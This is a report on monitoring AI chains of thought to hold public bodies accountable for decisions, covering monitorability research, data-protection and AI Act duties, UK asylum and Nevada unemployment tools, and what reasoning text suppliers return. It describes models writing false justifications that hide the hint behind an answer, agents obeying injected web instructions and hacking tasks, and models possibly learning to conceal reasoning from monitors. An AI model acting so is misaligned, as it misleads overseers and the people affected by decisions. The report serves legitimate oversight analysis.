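# Monitoring AI Chains of Thought for Accountability in Public-Sector Decisions

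## What a chain of thought is and why overseers read it

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as intermediate steps before it gives an answer or takes an action. For example, a model recommending whether an applicant qualifies for a grant might list the conditions, compare each with the documents on file, and note that a payslip is missing before writing its recommendation. Developers adopted the technique because it made models better at hard problems. Overseers later took an interest because the text is in ordinary language, is written before the answer, and may reveal a mistake or a motive that does not appear in the answer. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can rely on it. A public body that uses such a model to prepare decisions about people takes a position on this question, even if unintentionally.

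### From a prompting technique to a kind of model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in all the text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each run passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is, and each layer works on what the earlier layers have computed. A model that must reply at once with a single word therefore has only one run to work out the reply. If it first writes two hundred words of working, it gets about two hundred more runs, and each can build on results that earlier runs put into the text.

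Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how much writing out reasoning steps can help. They left the models unchanged and put worked examples, usually eight, before each question. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when the examples included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and 3 plus 6 is 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. Small models did not benefit, and tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

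Two control tests in that paper help show whether the text should be read as evidence. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of reasoning, which gave it the extra computation without any content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as answering directly, so the gain seems to have come from the content of the steps and from their coming first. An explanation written after the answer is therefore a different kind of text from a chain of thought, even where the two read alike. Wei and colleagues also checked 100 chains by hand. Of the 50 that ended in a right answer, 48 were sound and two got there by coincidence. Of the 50 that ended in a wrong one, slightly more than half contained major errors and the rest were near misses. They called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but added in the same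 sentence that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. That caveat still applies, although they were studying 2022 models doing mostly arithmetic.

For two years, models reasoned this way mostly because users prompted them to. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to do so, as described in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its September 2024 announcement of the model. In this method, the model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the kind of text that led to them more likely. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as an extension of the trick of telling a model to "think step by step". On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's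 earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent reasoning. Models trained this way are now called reasoning models. By August 2025, all the top-performing language models used a chain of thought, according to Tekofsky (2025) in *What's your AI thinking?*, who likens it to a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself.

In the same announcement, OpenAI raised the idea of monitoring the chain of thought, which it wrote would let it "read the mind" of the model, assuming the text was "faithful and legible". OpenAI reasoned that for this to work, it could not train the text to comply with policy or to please users. It also decided to show users a summary written by the model instead of the raw text, and named competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

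### Faithfulness, readability and monitorability

OpenAI's condition combines two properties, and a chain of thought can have one without the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought accurately represents what produced the model's answer. Readability, or legibility, is how easily a person can follow the text.

A chain of thought can be readable without accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer. In an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, described in the Brazilian magazine Exame in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers planted hints in test questions that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded models for choosing those answers. The models often left the hint out of their reasoning and made up a false justification for the wrong answer. Someone reading that reasoning would have seen an orderly argument but not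 learned that the hint had led the model to its answer.

Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can detect a stated property of a model's behaviour from the evidence available, here mainly its chain of thought. The overseer, or monitor, may be a person but is more often a second AI model. Published definitions differ in breadth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) keeps an earlier wording about identifying "particular aspects of a model's actions", such as whether it will cause harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, call an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

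A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even when it is far from fully faithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what agents have written when they fell for malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This sentence leaves out most of how the model came to obey a web page over its own user, but a monitor doesn't need that explanation to stop the payment.

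Monitorability therefore depends on what the overseer is looking for. If a chain of thought mentions an instruction hidden in an applicant's uploaded letter, a monitor can catch the manipulation. But the same text may contain nothing about whether the applicant's address affected the result, in which case even a careful reader can't tell from it.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues turned these observations into a research programme in July 2025. Their argument starts with how developers train reasoning models. Training pushes an ordinary model to look helpful and harmless in everything it writes, including any reasoning it writes out on request. Developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer, so training shapes its chain of thought mostly through what it contributes to that answer. Because the chain of thought is not graded directly, it may contain things the model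 has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues then give two reasons to expect useful content in the text. They call the first necessity. Inside a transformer, information can move up the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it cannot move back down. A result that forms near the top can reach the lower layers again only if the model writes it out as a token, which the next run reads in at the bottom. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Models also tend to use words in their usual senses because they learn from human writing. Korbak and colleagues call the combination of these two points the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and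 by default humans can understand it.

The "must" in that claim follows from the architecture, while the "by default" is a weaker observation about present models, which training could change. Even the architecture guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text. The paper acknowledges that a model could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part inside its layers, or could come to use words with private meanings. A developer could also adopt an architecture that reasons at length in internal numerical states and writes nothing down, an approach known as latent reasoning. Some harmful acts also take very little reasoning.

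That last weakness matters most for administrative work. Checking whether a form is complete, or whether an income falls below a limit, is probably not too difficult for a current model to do without writing out its reasoning. When the model could have reached the same answer without writing anything, the overseer cannot rely on necessity for assurance about what the text includes.

Models also tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to, a tendency called propensity. Agents that exploited flaws in their tasks or tampered with data have been observed writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so. In a talk on *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak adds that models often fail to keep information out of their chains of thought even when told to. He also thinks critics overstate the case against faithfulness, because they tend to test models on tasks that don't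 require a chain of thought, where the reasoning can be just for show. He may well be right about sabotage and cyberattacks, but his point is less reassuring for a benefits office, where much of the caseload is likely to be easy enough for a model to handle without a chain of thought.

A model's propensity to reason out loud can change. Korbak and colleagues mention that a training penalty on long reasoning might lead a model to skip steps an overseer needed to see, and that a model might learn that someone is reading its text and begin to hide things. They concede that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far is due to necessity and how much to propensity.

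Researchers have since found rough measures of both necessity and propensity. The measure for necessity is no-chain-of-thought capability, which is how hard a task a model can complete without writing any intermediate reasoning. As this capability rises, fewer tasks require a chain of thought. The measure for propensity is chain-of-thought controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about the form or content of its own chain of thought. Overseers can rely less on propensity as controllability rises. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect and concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

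### What the paper asked for, and who signed it

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability and to publish the results in system cards, the documents released with a model that report how it did in testing. They also want the scores to count in decisions about training and deployment. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that deploys a model with a new architecture whose reasoning nobody can read should explain the choice in the system card. They also say a small loss of monitorability may be worth accepting if supervising the reasoning directly makes the model behave dramatically better.

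They list several open problems for researchers. One is how to measure monitorability, since existing tests of faithfulness do not separate necessity from propensity and mostly use simple question-and-answer settings. Others are whether altering the chain of thought changes the answer, which training pressures reduce monitorability and by how much, and whether models can deliberately disguise their reasoning. They also ask when a monitor is good enough for a safety case to depend on it, and warn that its accuracy alone cannot settle this. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful where running the model again costs little.

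The authors take no position on whether developers should show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems, but it would also give companies a legal and reputational motive to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make the reasoning useless as evidence.

The paper's 41 authors include staff of competing companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon), AISI, universities, and independent research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Four other people endorsed it: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the AI company founders John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. All the authors wrote as individuals, so the paper does not bind their employers. None of the listed affiliations is with a court, an ombudsman or an audit office, and the paper's examples reflect this by dealing with sabotage,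 deception and theft of model weights.

### How industry and government took it up

The industry responded through the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up to work on safety. Its *Issue Brief* (2026), dated 27 January, proposes four norms for developers. They should publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. All else equal, they should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial problems, at least until researchers can read a model's internal states equally well. The Forum warns that monitoring is "not a silver bullet" and will miss harms that require no complex reasoning.

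The Forum goes further than Korbak and colleagues in two places. It states a preference between architectures, while they asked developers to weigh the choice and document it. It also refrains from recommending public disclosure of the reasoning, so that developers feel no pressure to sanitise the text, while Korbak and colleagues took no side on showing the reasoning to users. The Forum's argument has some force against public disclosure but is weaker against confidential access for a customer or an auditor, which the brief does not discuss. The norms are voluntary, and the Forum allows that other considerations may override several of them.

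In May 2026, AISI published a report on how oversight of AI systems might fail, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. Its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, treats the chain of thought as one of four things overseers can monitor, along with a model's internal activations, its external actions and its messages to other AI systems. The experts disagreed on whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm. If it would, losing readable reasoning would matter much less.

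AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, defines monitorability most broadly, as how well an overseer can work out what a system is doing and whether it is working as it should from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. AISI lists mistakes among the things a monitor should detect, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. It also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. On the same day, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

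### The interest of a public body

If monitoring also covers ordinary mistakes, it matters beyond the laboratories that build advanced models. A planning department or benefits office has good reason to worry that its model misread a date, ignored a medical letter, or gave weight to something it should have disregarded, even if the model is unlikely to copy its own weights to an outside server. The decision alone will often not reveal such mistakes. Two refusals can have identical wording even though one rests on the applicant's income and the other on an irrelevant remark in the file.

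Lawmakers and expert bodies have begun to expect organisations that use AI, as well as those that build it, to monitor it. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) cite the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which calls for monitoring agents' chains of thought as well as their inputs and outputs. They argue that the infrastructure for this is not yet mature. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, Gauci (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a report by the US standards institute NIST, which found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring AI systems in live use. NIST also found that suppliers and deployers hold different information about the same system, which can obscure who is accountable.

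The supplier decides how to train the model, whether its reasoning stays readable, and how much of the chain of thought a customer may see. The public body controls none of this, even though it must answer to the applicant.

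## What a public body must be able to show about a decision

When a benefits office refuses a claim, the claimant can usually ask why, and the office has to answer even if a supplier's model wrote the decision. What the office must be able to show depends on the country, how much of the decision the model made, and what the law there counts as an explanation.

### Justification and cause

An explanation of a decision can be a legal justification or an account of its causes. A justification sets out the facts the body found, the rule it applied, and how the rule leads from those facts to the result. Anyone with the file and the statute can check it. A causal explanation is a claim about which details in the file and which workings of the model led to this result and not another.

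Suppose an office uses an AI model to assess an application for a hardship grant and refuses it, citing thin evidence. The evidence is thin, and a tribunal might well agree with the refusal. But if the model would have accepted the same papers from someone with a different surname, the surname was a cause of the refusal, and the justification doesn't show that.

The same gap exists with human officials, because the grounds given in a refusal letter may not be what moved the person who signed it. Administrative law has long managed this through rules on bias and irrelevant considerations. An auditor can, however, test a model by running the same file again with only the surname changed, which nobody can do with an official who has already seen the case.

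Readers can easily mistake a chain of thought for both a justification of a decision and an account of what caused it. An office can check the justification against the file, but this won't show whether the causal account is true.

### Data protection law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. A benefits office would normally need the last exception, and the authorising law must then contain suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the GDPR itself requires at least that the person can get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 also prohibits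 basing such decisions on special categories of data, such as health and ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or the law allows it for a substantial public interest.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an official signs it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a lender drew strongly on it. That case concerned a private credit agency, but the same reasoning could apply to an office whose staff sign nearly every draft the model produces.

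Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The fullest reading of that phrase is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

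The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes this a duty to explain how the company reached the result that counted against her. A plausible account of how such scores generally work would not meet that duty.

The Court of Justice also ruled on the form of the explanation. An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The court decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must give one even if its system is complex. The court added that, for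 profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

A public body that sent an applicant only the model's chain of thought would therefore be taking a risk, because several pages of intermediate steps look a lot like the detailed description the court rejected. Even a short, clear chain of thought would be inadequate if it was not faithful. The court's suggestion about changed data may be more useful, since an office can directly test how changing the data affects the result.

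Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, an organisation that makes this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. These rules help an applicant only if the public body has the information, and a supplier may never have given that body the full chain of thought.

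### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists fields of use that can put a system in this class. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that these fields include migration and access to essential services. Asylum and benefits work can therefore both fall under the Act.

Four articles matter most to a body that has to account for a decision:

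- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it.
- Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.
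- Article 86 lets a person whom a decision significantly affects obtain a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. It must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles mentions a chain of thought. An office could probably satisfy Article 12 by logging times, inputs and outputs, without storing any reasoning. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output, so it applies to drafts that an official reviews and signs as well as to fully automated decisions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

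In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Articles 12, 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields. A system already in use by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An office that starts using a system in November 2027 could have almost three years before these duties apply to it, as long as the design does not change significantly. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change and end that grace period early.

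The right in Article 86 has formally existed since 2 August 2026, because that article was not postponed. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were, so it is unclear how much a claimant can get from Article 86 before December 2027.

### The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions solely by automated means, with tighter limits where they use special categories of data. They must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and a signature alone does not prove meaningful involvement. English common law imposes no general duty to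 give reasons, but fairness often requires them. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination and obliges public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups.

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an automated decision, so claimants rely mainly on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give notice of its reasons before cutting off welfare payments, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the government's interest in efficiency. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office also requires federal agencies to provide testing, human oversight and a way to appeal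 for "high-impact" AI. It does not cover programmes that states run with their own tools.

State law is unsettled. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. According to the National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 with more limited requirements for automated technology in "consequential decisions".

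Canada's federal government has the most specific rules of the three countries. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make administrative decisions or help an official make them. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, and their duties on notice, explanation and human involvement grow with that impact. They must give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that where a public body must give reasons, the reasons themselves must justify the decision to the people it affects.

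Legislators and courts have not generally separated justification from cause in these terms, so sorting the duties takes some interpretation.

| Duty | Does it ask for a justification? | Does it ask for causes? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | In part: the principles applied | Yes: the procedure actually applied and the data used |
| GDPR Article 22, special categories of data | No | Yes: whether the decision rests on such data |
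| AI Act Article 12 | No | Indirectly: logs help to reconstruct events |
| AI Act Article 86 | Yes: the main elements of the decision | In part: the role of the AI system |
| Duties to give reasons (UK, US, Canada) | Yes | Rarely |
| Canada's Directive | Yes: why | Yes: how |
| Discrimination law | Sometimes, as a defence | Often: whether a protected characteristic affected the result |

A public body that can soundly justify a decision but cannot show what led to it will satisfy most duties to give reasons. It will have trouble under data protection and discrimination law, where a claimant can accept every fact in the refusal letter and still ask what led to the refusal.

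### Asylum summaries in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has tried two language-model tools in asylum casework. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a chat-based search assistant that finds and summarises official information about conditions in applicants' home countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that argues that using the tools could be unlawful.

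The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two AI tools, a summariser and a search assistant, between May and December 2024. Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The search assistant saved an average of 37 minutes a case. Quality reviewers sampled decisions from the groups with and without each tool and upheld similar proportions. The Home Office concluded from this that the tools had made decisions neither better nor worse.

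That conclusion is weaker than it sounds for the summaries, because technical specialists read every summary before the officials did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore shows how officials decide with checked summaries, but not how they would decide with a flawed one, which would matter if the Home Office stopped checking them all. The evaluation also relied on self-reported data, and only 26 people answered the survey on the summaries.

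The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple. Some officials said this limited the time they saved, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The omission is more serious for accountability, because an official who doubts a sentence in a summary, or an applicant who believes the tool left something out, has to search the whole transcript to check.

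Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign paper from January, reports that the search assistant was already available to all asylum decision-makers. In March, a minister still described both tools as having been piloted, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The immigration law site EIN has since reported on a legal opinion that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The opinion is not a court ruling, but those who wrote it say it could help applicants challenge decisions in which officials used the tools.

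### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

In Nevada a model works much closer to the decision. Since 2023 the state's employment department has worked with Google on a tool to speed up the appeals it hears over unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how the tool compares the transcript of a Zoom hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then sends a recommended decision to the official in charge, called an appeals referee.

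By March 2026 the department was preparing to use the tool, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials said it could produce a ruling in 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without it. The referee must approve each ruling, which can add 10 to 30 minutes. The department does not need a claimant's consent to use the tool in their appeal.

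The contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine in ten decisions to be correct. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use information from all the documents. The department's director said it had fixed both problems. However, the accuracy target measures results, and a tool can reach the right result by applying the wrong law, which would leave the claimant with a faulty justification for a correct decision.

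The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry for the tool, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reports decisions up to 75% faster and "significantly improved" consistency, but gives no sample size or method. The entry predates the rollout that The Nevada Independent described, so the figures probably come from testing or limited use. State senator Dina Neal says in Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) that nobody has reviewed where the system may have failed or where staff may have trusted it too readily. Lawmakers plan to take up an oversight bill in the session that begins in February 2027.

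Federal law already obliges states to offer a fair hearing to people whose unemployment claims they deny. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, therefore overstates the gap when he argues in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that no statute, regulation or independent body protects claimants from the tool. But he is reasonably worried about the referees, who have to find errors in polished drafts quickly because the process is meant to save time.

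The Home Office and the Nevada department both describe people checking what their tools produce, but neither the Home Office's evaluation nor the department's award entry mentions anyone inspecting a chain of thought. The asylum pilots may have produced little reasoning to inspect, since they used GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. AISI, which is part of government, does study chains of thought, but it tests models rather than deciding cases.

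### A benefits office with 50,000 claims a month

A hypothetical benefits office decides 50,000 claims a month. A reasoning model from an outside supplier reads each file and drafts a decision, and an official signs it. The office stores a reasoning record with each case. This record is either the model's chain of thought or a summary of it, depending on what the supplier provides.

The caseload limits how much people can check. If officials spent ten minutes on each draft, the shortest review time reported in Nevada, they would need about 8,300 hours a month, or around 55 full-time staff, not counting time spent reading the reasoning records. If the model only just met Nevada's 90% target, 5,000 drafts a month would be wrong.

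A claimant, a manager or an auditor might want the reasoning records to show four different things:

- A forbidden factor. The office may need to know whether an applicant's ethnic origin, or something that stands in for it such as a surname or a postcode, affected the result. This is a question about causes. If the record mentions the surname as a reason for doubt, the office has found a problem. If it does not, the surname may still have made a difference.
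- A factual error. The model might treat a four-weekly payslip as a monthly one and get the applicant's income wrong. A record that includes the calculation can take a reviewer straight to the mistake, and the payslip then proves it.
- A misread rule. The model might apply the savings limit for couples to someone who lives alone. The record may show which limit it used, and the reviewer can compare this with the regulations. If the model made the same mistake in other files, a search of the records could help to find them.
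- How the office handled the case. An applicant may say that nobody considered a medical letter she sent in late. The record might contain a discussion of the letter, but system logs are better evidence of whether the model received it, and only the office's own records can show what the official did before signing. The same material may later become evidence if she appeals.

The office can confirm a suspected factual error or misread rule by checking the file and the regulations, without trusting the chain of thought. It has no comparable document that shows whether a forbidden factor influenced the model's answer. To rely on the chain of thought for that, the office would need to know how often the model omits factors that changed its answer.

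## Finding out which reasoning text the supplier provides

The benefits office stores a reasoning record with each claim. The record may contain the raw chain of thought, which is the model's intermediate text word for word, or a summary, often written by a second model. It may also be empty even though the model reasoned at length. In all three cases the office pays for the full reasoning, because suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic charge for it whether or not they show it.

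Reading the text is a poor way to find out whether it is the raw reasoning or a summary. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, includes a sample summary of how a Gemini model solved a quadratic equation. The summary is headed "My Thought Process" and includes the line "My gut tells me to try factoring". An official who found it in a case file could easily mistake it for the raw text. The office needs to check the supplier's documentation to find out which kind of text it will receive, and then specify that kind in the contract.

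### What each supplier returns

OpenAI does not give customers the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. Customers can get a summary if they ask for one in the request, but may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI to get summaries from the latest models. If the office's developers do not request summaries, its records will contain no reasoning, and the office may not notice until a claimant appeals.

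Anthropic has become more restrictive over time. Its older guide, *Extended thinking*, said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could contact Anthropic's sales team "in rare cases". A guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS's *Extended thinking*, referred such customers to their account team. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, rules out raw reasoning text under every display setting. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return no readable reasoning by default. An office would have to ask whether the old offer still applies.

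For Gemini models, customers can turn on "thought summaries", which Google defines as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. Google Cloud describes the display in Agent Studio, its tool for trying out models, first as "the full thinking process" and later as a summary. Its table of thinking levels stops at Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a buyer of the newer Gemini 4 Argon should get written confirmation of which reasoning text that model provides.

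Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a separate field that carries the chain of thought. Mistral AI, a French developer, returns a "full thinking chunk" when the customer chooses high reasoning effort and leaves it out when the customer chooses none. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to pass on the raw text from its open-weight model, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

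Suppliers also keep some of the data they process. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its main interface for reasoning models also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Anthropic keeps no prompts or outputs by default, with exceptions for certain models and flagged material, according to its *API and data retention*. Google's terms depend on the customer's contract and are set out in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. If an office buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's data terms apply instead of Anthropic's.

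| Supplier and model | What the customer receives | Who can read the raw text | How long the supplier keeps prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | A summary on request, otherwise nothing | The supplier | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, and at least 30 days as stored responses by default. Approved customers can get zero retention |
| Anthropic, Claude | A summary or nothing. Nothing is the default on newer models | The supplier | Not kept by default. 30 days for Fable and Mythos models, and up to 2 years for flagged sessions |
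| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | A summary on request | The supplier | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the office's machines | The raw text | The office | The office decides |
| Mistral Small 4, on the office's machines | The raw text at high effort | The office | The office decides |

The retention periods for hosted models cover prompts and responses, so the office should ask whether hidden reasoning is kept for the same length of time. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs they control for six months, which is longer than the default retention periods. The office should therefore save its own copy of each record when it decides the claim.

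The office also needs to know why a record is empty. Claude may skip its reasoning on a simple claim, and Google's *Gemini thinking* says that a summary can be empty if the model did too little reasoning. A fault can also leave the summary empty. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that three GPT-5 models were returning empty summaries at the "concise" setting. OpenAI and Google Cloud report how many reasoning tokens the model used, and the office can store that number with the case. If the count is 900 and the summary is empty, the model reasoned but the office has no record of its reasoning. For Claude, the office can check whether the response contains an empty thinking block or no thinking block.

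### Why suppliers withhold the raw text

One reason is competition, because a rival could train its own model to imitate the reasoning of a better one, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons when it launched o1, and it now describes limits on reusing its models' hidden reasoning as "safeguards against distillation".

Suppliers also cite safety. OpenAI writes in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries "for safety", and Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason. One plausible concern is that raw reasoning contains dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer.

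The remaining reason comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which worries that disclosure would push developers to sanitise the text. This concern is weaker when only a few auditors read the text in confidence.

A benefits office is not building a rival model and can promise not to train one on the text, which answers part of the supplier's competition argument. But it can't promise secrecy as firmly as a private company can, because freedom of information law or an appeal may require it to release the text. A supplier might reasonably worry about handing over 50,000 chains of thought a month on those terms. One answer is the trade-secret procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

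The office can argue that it needs access to the full reasoning text because it has to answer for the decision. It cannot examine or disclose text it never received, or check a supplier's assurance that the reasoning contained nothing improper. The argument is weaker for simple errors, which a reviewer can often confirm from a summary and the file.

### What a summary can lose

Suppose the model writes 3,000 words about a claim. It works out the applicant's income, remarks in one sentence that she lives in an area with a lot of fraud, checks her savings and decides that the evidence is insufficient. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning. A summariser with that aim would probably keep the income, the savings and the decision about the evidence, but it might well drop the remark about the area, even though that remark may be why the model found the evidence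 insufficient.

Even a full chain of thought may omit a factor that mattered. A summary may also leave out a factor that the model did write about. A summariser can make the reasoning look better than it was, for example by dropping an abandoned calculation or turning a muddled passage into a clear one. None of the three suppliers gives an error rate for its summaries in these guides.

For this reason, test results for raw text do not apply to summaries. Suppose a postcode changed the decision in 100 cases, and the raw text mentions it in 60 of them. If the summariser keeps 70% of those mentions, a supplier that tested the raw text could truthfully report 60%, but the office would find the postcode mentioned in only 42% of the summaries of these cases. The office can't work out its own figure from the supplier's unless it knows what share of mentions the summariser keeps.

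That performance can also change. In its older guide, AWS cautioned that its instructions to the summarising model were "subject to change", so the records might become less informative even if the main model stayed the same. Some Claude models also write short progress notes for the person watching them as they use tools such as a database search. If the customer asks for summaries, these notes come back in the same form as the summarised reasoning, so the customer cannot tell them apart. An auditor might then mistake a progress note for part of the model's reasoning.

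The office can deal with much of this by testing the exact text it will store. The result will reflect the model and the summariser together, which is what the office needs to decide how far to rely on its records. Only someone with the raw text can find out which of the two left something out.

### Three arrangements for the benefits office

The office could negotiate access to the raw reasoning text of a hosted model. It could then keep using a leading model and run its own monitor on the full reasoning. Storage would cost little, since 50,000 claims a month at 5,000 tokens each would produce about one gigabyte of text. Getting the supplier to agree would be difficult. A single office has little bargaining power, though a national government buying for many bodies would have more. Claimants' files would still go to the supplier. OpenAI, for instance, offers storage in the UK but not processing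 there, so it may process a British office's files abroad.

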